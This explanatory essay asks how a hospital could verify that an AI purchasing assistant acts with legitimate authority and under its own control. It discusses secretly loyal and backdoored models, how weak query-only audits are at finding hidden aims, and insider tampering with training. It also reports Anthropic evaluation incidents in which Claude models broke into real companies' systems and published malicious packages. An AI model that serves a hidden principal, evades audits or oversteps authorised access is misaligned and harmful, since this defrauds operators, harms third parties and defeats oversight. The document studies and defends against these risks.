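Running the assistant in its own building would give the hospital much more control. Vinjam and Narukulla describe a shared machine for 50 to 200 users that would cost $80,000–250,000, and suggest regional hospitals as buyers. With open weights, the hospital could keep using the same model even if its developer went out of business or withdrew it. The hospital would need staff to maintain the machine, and the chips would probably still come from abroad. But a foreign company could not switch off the assistant by closing an account.

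The hospital would then be the operator that others have to check. A patient who wants to know which model wrote a letter can't inspect the hospital's servers, so the hospital would need attestation or an auditor to convince outsiders. Open weights make this easier because an auditor can hash a public copy of the model or use it to test the answers. If the hospital has fine-tuned the model, the auditor also needs the modified weights.

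Several independent roots of trust reduce dependence on any one manufacturer, but the hospital has to decide how to combine them. If it requires valid statements from both Intel and NVIDIA, a forger has to defeat both, but either company can stop the assistant by withdrawing its certificates. Accepting a statement from either one prevents a single company from stopping the assistant, but then a forger needs to defeat only one. Both companies are also subject to American law, so a European government worried about an order from Washington would want at least one root from a manufacturer outside American jurisdiction.

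## Can it be shown that a model serves no hidden principal?

Suppose the hospital runs its assistant in its own building, and attestation confirms that the approved model and instructions are in place. Whenever two wholesalers offer similar gloves, the assistant buys from the same one, which charges slightly more. Nothing in the hospital's records looks wrong, because the orders carry valid signatures, stay within their limits and appear in the log. If the hospital buys €2.7 million of supplies a year this way and pays 2% too much, it loses €54,000.

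The assistant may have a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper by Kwon and colleagues, uses the term when a model advances a specific actor's interests without operators, auditors or users being told, and calls that actor the principal. Here the hospital is the declared principal, and the wholesaler would be a hidden one.

In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper, Kwon and colleagues add that somebody must have caused the loyalty intentionally. This separates it from several other reasons for the same purchase:

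| Why the assistant chooses the wholesaler | What this is | Did somebody intend it? | Does the hospital know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's published rules say that the assistant favours business partners | Open bias | Yes | Yes, if it reads the rules |
| Training left the assistant with an aim nobody chose, such as finishing orders quickly at any price | Accidental misalignment | No | No |
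| A clerk asked for that wholesaler | Ordinary obedience | Yes, the clerk | Yes, from the log |
| Somebody trained the assistant to favour the wholesaler and kept it quiet | Secret loyalty | Yes | No |

All four produce the same order for gloves, so the order alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, reserve the term for models that look for ways to help their hidden principal in many different situations. They think current models lack the ability to do this but may soon acquire it. They class anything that needs a trigger as a backdoor. Kwon and colleagues count both kinds as secret loyalties, the first broad and the second narrow.

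### Grok and Elon Musk's opinions

The best-known case of a chatbot deferring to an undeclared party was probably an accident. In July 2025, within two days of the release of xAI's Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes looked up the views of Elon Musk, xAI's owner, before answering political questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking Grok which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and requesting a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts and answered "Israel". In another user's test, it searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

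Willison got Grok to repeat its system prompt and found no instruction to consult Musk. When asked whom "one" should support, Grok compared both sides' arguments at length. Willison guessed that Grok could identify Musk as xAI's owner and turned to his views when asked for its own opinion. On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation and added an instruction that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025), xAI also said it was working on a fix to the underlying model.

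On this evidence Grok had no secret loyalty, because nobody seems to have intended the behaviour, but outsiders cannot confirm that. The prompt came from the chatbot and the explanation from the company, and neither shows what was in the training data. Users noticed the behaviour because Grok displayed its searches. A model that had learned to prefer somebody's opinions would not have needed to look them up, so users would have seen no such searches.

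### What auditors found with different access

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden aim that researchers had planted in a model. They trained the model to seek high scores from the programs that grade answers during training, even where those programs were mistaken. Four teams who knew nothing about this aim then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the aim, using methods that included searching the data and examining the model's internal calculations. The fourth team could only send the model queries and did not find the aim.

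With only four teams, the single failure would have fallen on the query-only team one time in four even if access had made no difference. The planted aim also favoured no person or company, so the game tested the search for hidden aims in general. Still, the result matters for customers because most third-party auditors can only query a model, according to *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank. Experiments in 2026 with models built for testing, including those in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, also found that query-only audits were weak and that inspecting the training data was more useful.

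A larger test used an AI system as the auditor. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including a secret geopolitical loyalty. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Tools that examined the model's internal calculations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and made almost no difference on another. One of these tools reduced the overall rate to 22.3%. The auditor often failed to use a helpful tool or to draw the right conclusion from what it found.

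These percentages are averages that include easily spotted behaviours such as flattery, so they don't give the detection rate for secret loyalties. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better. Sheshadri and colleagues also did not test access to the training data, which had helped the human teams. Their results are therefore compatible with those of the 2025 game, but they suggest that giving an auditor the weights achieves little unless the auditor knows how to use them.

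The hospital has the weights of its assistant and its own patient letters, but it doesn't have the data the supplier used to train the general model. An undisclosed preference could have come from that data.

### How provenance narrows the search

The explanations in the table differ in how the preference got into the model, so training records could help distinguish them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers log every change to their datasets and require more than one person to approve it. For synthetic data, they want a record of which model wrote each example, so that engineers can find the affected data if that model later turns out to be compromised. They also recommend signing the checkpoints and having an independent party confirm before release that the deployed model is the approved one.

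The training code needs the same protection. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* calls for "two-party control" of all systems used to develop, train and deploy the most capable models. Under this rule, no engineer could change the training code alone. If someone later found a hidden loyalty, they could also use the approval records to see whom to question.

Complete records require a lot of storage. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes, so saving it after each of 100,000 training steps would take 200,000 terabytes. Banerjee and Aarne consider this a major obstacle. Proofs of training could reduce the number of copies needed, but for the largest models these proofs are still mostly a proposal.

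Developers themselves have only some of the necessary records and checks in place. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027 and to have AI search them for signs that insiders, attackers or AI models have manipulated training. The company has also built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a specific set of weights. But in October 2026 it reported that it had stopped routinely running a separate check on samples of its later-stage training data because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed.

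That may be a sensible use of staff time. But a check that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would have found a problem if there were one. Banerjee and Aarne suggest measuring how well the filters work by adding known bad examples to the data and counting how many they catch.

### When the people in charge are the source

All these controls depend on the honesty of the people who approve changes. If the chief executive of the hospital's supplier wanted the model to favour a friend's company, they could order certain training data to be added through the proper channels. Two employees who report to the chief executive might approve the order without knowing its purpose. The provenance record would then be complete and accurate, with a valid signature at every step.

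Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, give business reasons for unusual access and influence internal reviews. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk, especially once AI systems have replaced the employees who might object. Ordinary engineers are also a risk, because they work directly with the data and weights and attract less attention than executives.

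The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows how little an internal record can help in such a case. In 2015 the company admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A signed history of that software would have correctly shown that the code came from Volkswagen. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on the road.

Kwon and colleagues therefore want access rules with no default trust, "including for executives". This works only if someone the executives cannot dismiss holds one of the keys or sees the logs. An outside auditor could do this, but would also have to understand what the training data were for, because a file of favourable articles about one company might look like ordinary business news.

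### Do defenders have the advantage?

Kwon and colleagues call the threat serious but think researchers can make progress against it. They argue that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny can deal with open loyalties, but that secret ones are meant to avoid such scrutiny and so need technical solutions. They find gaps in all four existing kinds of defence: checks on data, tests of behaviour, study of a model's internals and monitoring in use. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists the five lines of research they propose:

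- build test models with known loyalties;
- measure how well existing defences find them;
- study which attacks are practical;
- protect the safety tools themselves from tampering;
- learn to detect and remove a loyalty after training.

A more optimistic argument is that defenders have advantages against secret loyalties that they lack against accidental misalignment. A secret loyalty has a beneficiary, so testers can list likely ones and check each. The hospital could show its assistant 200 pairs of offers that are identical except for the wholesalers' names, swapping the names between offers at random. An assistant with no preference should pick each name about 100 times. The probability that it would pick either name 130 or more times by chance is less than 1 in 10,000.

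The result would show a preference but not its cause, since the wholesaler's name might be more common in the training data. The test also works only if the right name is on the list and the assistant behaves during the test as it does in real purchases. Long lists produce false alarms, as testing thousands of planted markers does.

Another advantage is that somebody who has corrupted one company's model has probably not corrupted its competitors' models in the same way. Misalignment, by contrast, might affect models from different companies, because the companies use similar training methods. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy from several developers and use the models to check each other's work. A hospital could have a second company's model review its choice of suppliers. This check would miss a hidden loyalty if one model had learned from the other's answers, or if the same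 party had influence over both companies.

Finally, a developer that traces a loyalty to its source can dismiss or prosecute the person responsible, whereas accidental misalignment may return in the next training run. This helps less if the culprit is a foreign intelligence service or the person who would have to order the investigation. The argument is a fair reason to think that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, though both could still be very hard. It is weakest where one powerful party influences every developer.

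### Governments that test for loyalty

A national government could have that kind of influence. FAI argues that the US agencies able to examine leading models for secret loyalties all belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to look for loyalties to a foreign state or an AI company, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president or another senior official.

The same executive branch has great power over the developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them worth up to $200 million each. The executive also grants export licences for chips and brings competition cases. FAI concludes that the access that lets a government verify that a model has no hidden loyalty also lets it shape the model's behaviour. An official could reject a model for being "biased" until the developer made it more favourable to the administration.

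Nobody would have to make an explicit demand. In their FAI article, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman expect companies to adjust their models in advance if they think this will win approval or a contract. Publishing every change that officials request would discourage open pressure, but if a developer had guessed what officials wanted, there would be no request to publish.

FAI proposes an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps in Congress's Government Accountability Office. The evaluator would test whether models put the law and the Constitution above any official. It would report to Congress and publish its results where possible. Until such an evaluator exists, independent researchers could test the commercial models that many officials already use.

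FAI's argument is about incentives, and the article gives no example of a US official demanding a secret loyalty. Its remedy would also be weaker if one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. Several evaluators with different funders would be safer than one, if they could inspect the model but not change it. Publishing the tests would let critics see what each evaluator counted as loyalty, but developers could then train their models to pass them.

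### What an audit can honestly state

No audit today can establish that a model serves no hidden principal. A January 2026 study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that the company's pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage Anthropic openly. The next month, Anthropic warned that planted, narrowly targeted behaviours would be "especially difficult to catch", NDTV reported. Later in 2026, after Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment that severe. Those incidents did not involve a secret loyalty, but Anthropic's auditors missed the problem despite having far better access than a customer would.

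A clean result still has some value. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that its assistant has a secret loyalty. It hires an auditor who would find one 58% of the time, borrowing the best result from *AuditBench*, and who never accuses an innocent model. If the auditor finds nothing, the remaining chance is:

```
(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) = 0.045
```

The audit lowers the estimated risk of a hidden loyalty from 10% to about 4.5%. The real risk could be much higher, because nobody knows whether auditors find loyalties planted by a determined adversary as often as they find researchers' test cases.

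So an auditor could responsibly sign a statement like this: "We had the weights, the fine-tuning data and the approval records for six weeks, but not the supplier's original training data. We tested for favouritism towards 40 named parties in purchasing and in letters to patients. Our methods found 11 of 20 hidden aims planted in comparable models. We found none in this one." The statement would cover only the version the auditor examined, so the hospital would need a new audit after the supplier's next update.

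## What would it take to verify a claim of sovereignty over an AI system?

An audit for hidden loyalties covers only whom the model serves. Sovereignty also requires final authority over the assistant and practical control of it. Nobody can check all three at once, but an auditor can divide the claim into questions with definite answers.

Suppose the assistant is back in the cloud company's data centre. The building is in Europe, the cloud company has an American parent, and the hospital's website describes the assistant as "fully sovereign". The auditor might ask:

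| Question | What can settle it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the weights and instructions? | Cryptography, plus an inspection of administrator accounts | A way in that nobody has found |
| Who can read the patients' data? | Nothing settles it fully; cryptography and inspection narrow it down | Whether somebody kept a copy |
| Can the hospital refuse an update? | A live drill and the contract | Whether the old version stays safe to use |
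| Can the hospital stop the system? | A live drill | Copies of the weights elsewhere |
| Can it keep the system running if a supplier withdraws? | A live drill | Years without repairs or security fixes |
| Can a foreign court or government compel a supplier? | Legal analysis | Secret orders and future laws |

### Running the drills

To test whether the hospital can stop the assistant, the auditor arrives unannounced and asks the duty manager to shut it down using only the hospital's own staff. The auditor times them, then asks the wholesaler and the bank whether any orders arrived afterwards. Switching off the main assistant may not be enough, because the glove agent has its own grant until Friday and may run on another machine.

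Testing whether the hospital can refuse an update takes longer. The hospital declines the next version and, a month later, uses attestation to check that the old one is still running. The auditor also reads the contract. If it lets the cloud company retire any version after six months' notice, the hospital can delay an update but not refuse it.

For the withdrawal drill, engineers disconnect a copy of the system from everything the supplier operates, and staff use it for a normal day's work. They may find that nobody can log in, because the supplier also runs the login service. A licence that the software renews every 72 hours would still work during a one-day drill but fail on the fourth day, so the drill has to run longer than the longest timer. Setting the test copy's clock forward can reveal some of these timers sooner.

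Anthropic's customers lost access to two of its models in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to a law firm's commentary on Mondaq, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not identify users' nationality in real time. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government then relaxed the controls and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide.

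A European hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access to it for more than two weeks, even if it had broken no rule. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a hospital that had rehearsed switching to one of them could have resumed work quickly. A hospital that held a model's weights itself could have carried on as before.

### Europe's Cloud Sovereignty Framework

Public buyers in Europe already try to grade sovereignty. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) sets eight objectives for companies that want to sell cloud services to EU institutions:

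| Objective | Weight in the score | Example of what the buyer considers |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | Protection against a change of control |
| Legal | 10% | Exposure to foreign laws that reach into Europe |
| Data and AI | 10% | Whether only the customer controls the encryption keys |
| Operational | 15% | Whether EU staff can run the service without a foreign vendor |
| Supply chain | 20% | Where the hardware and software come from |
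| Technology | 15% | Whether outsiders may inspect and modify the software |
| Security and compliance | 10% | Whether security teams work under EU law |
| Environment | 5% | Energy use and dependence on scarce materials |

A weighted score can hide a serious weakness. A provider with full marks on seven objectives and none on the legal one would score 90%, although a foreign court might be able to obtain everything the provider stores. The European Commission therefore also gives each objective a *Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level* (SEAL) from 0 to 4. Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* explains that a provider's overall level is its lowest level on any objective, and that the score is used only to rank providers that have reached the buyer's minimum.

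The SEAL levels partly cover what happens if a supplier withdraws. At SEAL-2, the minimum in the Commission's first tender, the service would continue but might lose updates and security patches. SEAL-3 requires a complete guarantee of continued operation and complete insulation from non-EU law. SEAL-4 requires full EU control with no critical dependency outside the Union. The guidance describes SEAL-4 as "not today relevant" because Europe depends on others for chips and hardware.

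The public body buying the service checks the bidder's claims using answers to 43 questions, supporting documents and public information. Bidders answer 19 of the questions separately for every technical layer, which helps expose a foreign component inside a European product. In April 2026 the European Commission used this method to award a €180 million contract to four providers, according to its *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026). The guidance lists reliance on "self-assessment and self-declaration" as a limitation, because buyers must do a lot of work to evaluate bidders' claims. Watching a disconnection drill would give a buyer better evidence than a written guarantee.

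### Audits of ownership

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, proposed on 3 June 2026, would add outside audits. Its annexes define four assurance levels for cloud services sold to public bodies. At level 1, the provider must be established in the EU and keep its infrastructure and customers' data there. Level 2 allows foreign ownership if the provider can prevent the owner's government from reading data or disrupting the service. Level 3 generally excludes foreign control, with an exception for countries the Commission has approved. Level 4 has no such exception and also bars foreign companies from controlling the software's development.

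For levels 2 to 4, auditors would check a company's address, but they would also trace its shareholders up to the ultimate owners, read the rules for appointing directors, and work out whether any shareholder could block a strategic decision. They would also look for influence through loans or commercial contracts. These methods are suitable for finding out who controls a company, which auditors could not learn from any cryptographic key.

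Audits are weaker for finding out what happens to data. To check that nobody uses customers' data to train a foreign AI system, the auditors would rely on contracts, data flow diagrams, model documentation and provenance records. A provider that secretly trained on the data could still produce all of these documents.

The draft also excludes hardware from its criteria. A provider could therefore reach level 4 with American chips, although the same chips make the Commission's own SEAL-4 unrealistic. Level 4 therefore does not guarantee complete independence. According to Mondaq, the Commission expects about 70% of public-sector workloads to need only level 1 and about 1% to need level 4. The law is unlikely to pass before 2027 and may change before then.

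### SecNumCloud and Gaia-X

France has run a stricter scheme for years. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, awards the SecNumCloud qualification to cloud services that meet its security rules. Since 2022 these rules have also covered foreign law. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU, and non-EU shareholders may own at most 24% individually and 39% together. An approved assessor audits the service, ANSSI makes the final decision, and the provider must renew the qualification at least every three years.

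In December 2025 ANSSI qualified a cloud service from S3NS, a subsidiary of the French company Thales. The service runs on Google's technology. S3NS can satisfy the ownership test because Thales controls it, but it still depends on Google for software updates. The qualification is therefore better evidence that data is protected from foreign access than that the service could operate long term without Google.

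Gaia-X, a European association of companies and research organisations, relies more on cryptography. A provider publishes signed credentials stating, for example, who owns it and where it processes data. Software at a *clearing house* checks the signatures, the format and whether the issuer is on a list of trusted issuers, then issues a signed result that other software can read. Gaia-X also awards labels. For the highest label, a provider must have its headquarters in Europe and process data only there, and many of the criteria require outside certification.

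| Scheme | Who checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Sovereignty Framework | The public body buying the service | Depends heavily on what bidders declare |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Auditors, for levels 2 to 4 | Still a proposal, and leaves out hardware |
| SecNumCloud | An approved assessor, then ANSSI | A qualified service may still need foreign technology |
| Gaia-X | Clearing-house software, plus outside assessors for the higher labels | A valid signature can cover a false declaration |

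All four schemes rate cloud services, so the hospital could rent computers from a top-rated provider and still run a model whose supplier had kept the right to replace it.

### Vendors' promises and foreign orders

*Enabling AI sovereignty on AWS*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines AI sovereignty in terms of customers' "control and choice". Customers can choose chips, models and locations, including physically separate installations. The company's strongest claim is that Nitro, the system beneath its modern rented computers, is designed with "no mechanism for anyone at AWS to access customer data". The security firm NCC Group reviewed that design.

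A published design that an outside firm has examined is much better evidence than a bare promise, but a design review does not show what is running on a particular machine today. The claim also concerns access to data, and AWS offers no comparable evidence about what would happen if a government ordered it to stop serving a customer. A customer who can choose between suppliers still lacks final authority if each supplier could receive the same order.

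On 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath about legal demands for data before a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing. A senator asked him to guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but that such a transfer had never happened. His testimony is better evidence than most marketing because lying under oath is a crime and his answer was bad for Microsoft's business.

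The main concern was the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control in response to a valid legal demand, even if the data are stored abroad. The law firm CMS argues that the position is "more nuanced than a simple EU/non-EU divide". US authorities still need a legal basis for each demand, and a European provider with enough business in the United States may also fall under American jurisdiction. Buying from a European provider therefore does not guarantee that US authorities cannot demand the data.

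AWS's claim and Carniaux's answer can both be true. A provider might be legally required to hand over whatever data it controls but be technically unable to read it. The hospital can make the provider less likely to be able to read the data by keeping the encryption keys itself and releasing them only to attested machines. But encryption doesn't protect against an order like the one of 12 June, which cut off the service without requiring any data to be handed over.

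### A check just before the action

One proposal would let an organisation keep authority over actions prepared on foreign computers. Das (2026), in *When Data Leaves Its Originating Jurisdiction, Who Controls It?*, separates the place where a computer does the work from the authority to let the result take effect. Suppose the assistant runs abroad and prepares to send a patient's letter to a laboratory:

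1. The software describes the planned action, including the letter, the recipient and the purpose. The letter stays where it is.
2. A protected program compares the description with the hospital's policy and checks that nobody has revoked the permission.
3. If everything matches, the program issues an authorisation for this one action.
4. A gateway at the last point before the letter leaves compares the authorisation with the actual letter and recipient. It marks the authorisation as used, then releases the letter.

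The gateway withholds the letter if there is no valid authorisation. Das also allows designs that require two parties, such as the hospital and a regulator, to both approve the policy. The system does slow work in advance, such as fetching policies and checking remote machines, to avoid a long delay for each letter. The gateway then makes only short local checks, which may miss a recent revocation.

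The document is an individual draft from September 2026 that the IETF has not endorsed, and it expires on 14 March 2027. Das acknowledges that the check is useless if the letter can leave by another route, such as a backup or a file export. Cryptography cannot prove where a computer is; it can only establish which evidence of location the system relied on. The draft does not settle whose law should prevail if two countries claim authority over the same letter.

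A further weakness is that the design gives the hospital a veto but little positive control. The hospital could stop a letter from leaving but could not make a foreign operator keep the assistant running. The operator might also be able to read the letter during processing, or a government could order the operator to remove the gateway. The design would help the hospital restrict or stop the assistant's actions if the hospital could verify that the gateway was in place and covered every exit.

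### Where authority begins

The wholesaler can trace the glove agent's grants back to the hospital's own key, but the signatures end there. The hospital's authority comes from the law that created it, and its board's authority comes from an appointment under that law. A private clinic's authority might come from ownership. Every chain of delegation starts with a grantor whose right comes from outside the chain.

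Public company registers can provide evidence of that right because they list the people who may represent a company. EU law generally lets others rely on an entry even if the appointment was irregular, unless they knew about the irregularity. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, has created a signed credential that links a person's cryptographic key to an official role. A court order can replace a disputed register entry or specify whose instructions a bank must follow.

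Requiring several people to approve important changes also helps. If three of five board members must sign before anyone can replace the assistant's standing instructions, a single thief or rebellious director cannot do it. But three signatures show only that three key holders agreed, and those people may no longer be on the board.

In June 2020 the board of Arm China, a joint venture of the British chip designer Arm, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Allen Wu. Wu refused to leave and kept the company's official seal, which works much like a signature in China. He held the working seal against the board's decision for nearly two years, until local authorities registered new representatives in 2022 and Arm regained control.

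Governments can split in the same way. Days after the army seized power in Myanmar in February 2021, somebody tried to move about $1 billion from the central bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The request came in the central bank's name, but American officials blocked it. Venezuela had two central bank boards, one appointed by Nicolás Maduro and the other by Juan Guaidó, and both claimed gold worth nearly $2 billion at the Bank of England. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that British courts had to accept the British government's recognition of Guaidó as president. A court in a country that recognised Maduro could have reached the opposite result from the same documents.

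If two governments claimed a national health service's AI system, each might hold keys that passed every check. The operators could agree in advance that if they receive conflicting instructions, they will continue routine care but freeze all changes to the system until a named court decides. This would stop either side from seizing the system quickly, but it would also let anyone with a key block urgent changes by starting a dispute. It would fail if the two sides did not recognise the same court.

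### Is legitimacy something a verifier can look up?

On one view, sovereignty is a legal fact. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a legal system rests on a rule that officials accept in practice for recognising valid law. A wholesaler can therefore look up who runs a hospital without judging whether that person deserves to. The UK Supreme Court similarly relied on the government's recognition of Guaidó. This approach is quick and predictable, but it fails when officials disagree about the rule, as they do after a coup. Hart accepted that a legal system could break down this way.

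Others judge authority by the fairness of the procedure. A board that dismissed its director after proper notice, a hearing and a vote has a better claim than one that met secretly, even if both registered the result. Records such as minutes, invitations and signed votes let an outsider check what happened. But the outsider must already know who was entitled to vote, which is the same difficulty as deciding who may consent for a community. A fair vote can also approve something that no board has the right to do.

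A more sceptical view is that legitimacy is a judgment no record can settle. Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate over people if obeying it helps them follow the reasons that apply to them better than deciding for themselves would. No signature or register can show that. The practical objection is that a wholesaler with an order due on Friday cannot settle the question of legitimacy first, and if everyone waited for certainty, the people who held the keys would stay in control.

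The register is enough to verify an ordinary order, and insisting on more would only cause delay. If a board is disputed, verification requires evidence about procedure and usually a court. The sceptics are right about rival governments, because somebody has to decide which institutions to recognise before any record counts as official. Good records still help, because they limit what either side can claim about who appointed whom and when.

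### A grantor without authority: the 2026 cyber tests

A principal cannot grant authority that it lacks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what can happen when a test doesn't account for this limit. Anthropic gave its Claude models "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find hidden information. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access but did not limit where they could search. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the tests.

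In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. An internal research model scanned around 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the target was real. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

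Anthropic and Irregular could authorise attacks on their own test machines, but neither could authorise attacks on a stranger's computers. Even if they had signed every instruction and logged every grant, the complete chain would not have authorised those attacks, because the first grantor had no right over the targets. An agent whose regular work is attacking systems would need permission from each target's owner, listing exact addresses instead of a company name. A gateway outside the model could then block traffic to any other address.

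The models' dispositions mattered too. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it revised this view and also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real, but assumed that it was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the right name. The model rarely looked for evidence about whether the attack was authorised, but when researchers replayed parts of the run with added clues that it was not, the model went ahead much less often.

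Even when an AI system is given access on purpose, that does not authorise everything it does with the access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, a test at the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access but took a series of unauthorised actions.

### Supplier against state: the dispute over military use

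In Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, each side had some real authority, and each claimed the final say over how the military used Claude. The facts below come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which calls the department by its newer name, the Department of War.

The department had used Claude under a contract that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it demanded the right to use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it thought Claude was not safe for either purpose. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company to agree within three days. If it refused, the department would either declare it a supply chain risk or consider using the Defense Production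 Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Anthropic replied that it accepted the department's right to make military decisions and had offered to help it switch suppliers.

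The control tests give a more precise picture than either side's slogans:

| Power | Who had it |
|---|---|
| Read the department's prompts | Not Anthropic |
| Alter or shut down a deployed model | Not Anthropic |
| Enforce the two restrictions by technical means | Not Anthropic; they existed only in the contract |
| Train the next model | Anthropic |
| Test a new model before military use | The department and its cloud providers |
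| Choose another supplier | The department |

Therefore, neither the department nor Anthropic had complete sovereignty over the system. The department could keep using a model it already had even if Anthropic objected, but it depended on Anthropic for a better one. Anthropic could influence future models and contracts but could not stop an operation.

The court accepted these facts because the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence. That is a sound basis for deciding a lawsuit, but it is weaker than an independent inspection of the machines. The government also argued that Anthropic could secretly change a model before delivering it, but conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. The concession helped Anthropic's case, though it also implies that the other models carry at least as much of this risk.

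On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process beforehand. Hegseth had legal power to designate supply chain risks, but Anthropic did not meet the law's definition, and the government conceded that it made procedural errors. The designation therefore exceeded Hegseth's authority, even though his signature on it was genuine.

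The ruling did not give Anthropic the final say over military uses. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier, and by June it had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, MeriTalk reported. It planned to finish by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. Fortune (2026) expected the government to fight the ruling. In a related case, a federal appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the Pentagon's restrictions during the litigation, so American courts had not yet agreed.

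### The hospital's claim, part by part

The table below covers the hospital's original claim that the assistant acts with the hospital's legitimate authority, and the further claim that the hospital has sovereignty over the system. Its entries apply to a hospital that uses the best methods available, including some that few hospitals could afford.

| Part of the claim | Best available evidence | Whom one must trust | What remains unverified |
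|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital had permission to train on the letters | Consent records signed by patients, with the notice they saw; an audit comparing them with the letters | The staff who collected consent; the auditor | Whether patients understood and felt free to refuse; what relatives named in the letters wanted |
| The model came from those letters and the licensed model | A commitment made before training; an auditor's re-run of all 200 steps; the supplier's signature on the licensed model | The auditor; the supplier | What the supplier used to train the general model |
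| The approved model and instructions are running | Attestation of the software and weights, with a rule that rejects unsigned instructions | The chip makers; whoever guards the machines; the software's reviewers | Undiscovered flaws and physical tampering |
| Somebody authorised this order | A signed request, a chain of grants and a current revocation check | The key holders; the devices that display and sign requests | Whether the person read and wanted what they approved |
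| That person was entitled to | The hospital's spending rules, appointment records and, in a dispute, a court order | The board; the register; the court | Who has the right to decide if the board or the state is itself in dispute |
| The record is complete | A witnessed log, compared with the wholesaler's and the bank's records | The witnesses; outside parties that might collude | Internal actions that left no trace elsewhere |
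| The system serves no undisclosed party | A loyalty audit that states its access, tests and detection rate | The auditor; the supplier, for training data the auditor did not see | Any loyalty that the tests missed |
| Nobody else can read patients' data | Encryption keys held by the hospital; attested machines; an inspection of access rights | The chip makers; the cloud company's staff | Whether somebody has already made a copy |
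| The hospital can change or stop the assistant, and refuse updates | Unannounced drills; the contract | The auditor who watched the drills | Copies running elsewhere; what happens when support for the old version ends |
| The assistant would survive a supplier's withdrawal | A disconnection drill longer than any licence timer | The engineers who list the dependencies | Years without new chips or security fixes |
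| No foreign authority can override the hospital | An analysis of ownership, contracts and the laws that reach each supplier | The lawyers; the suppliers' disclosures | Secret orders, and laws that do not exist yet |
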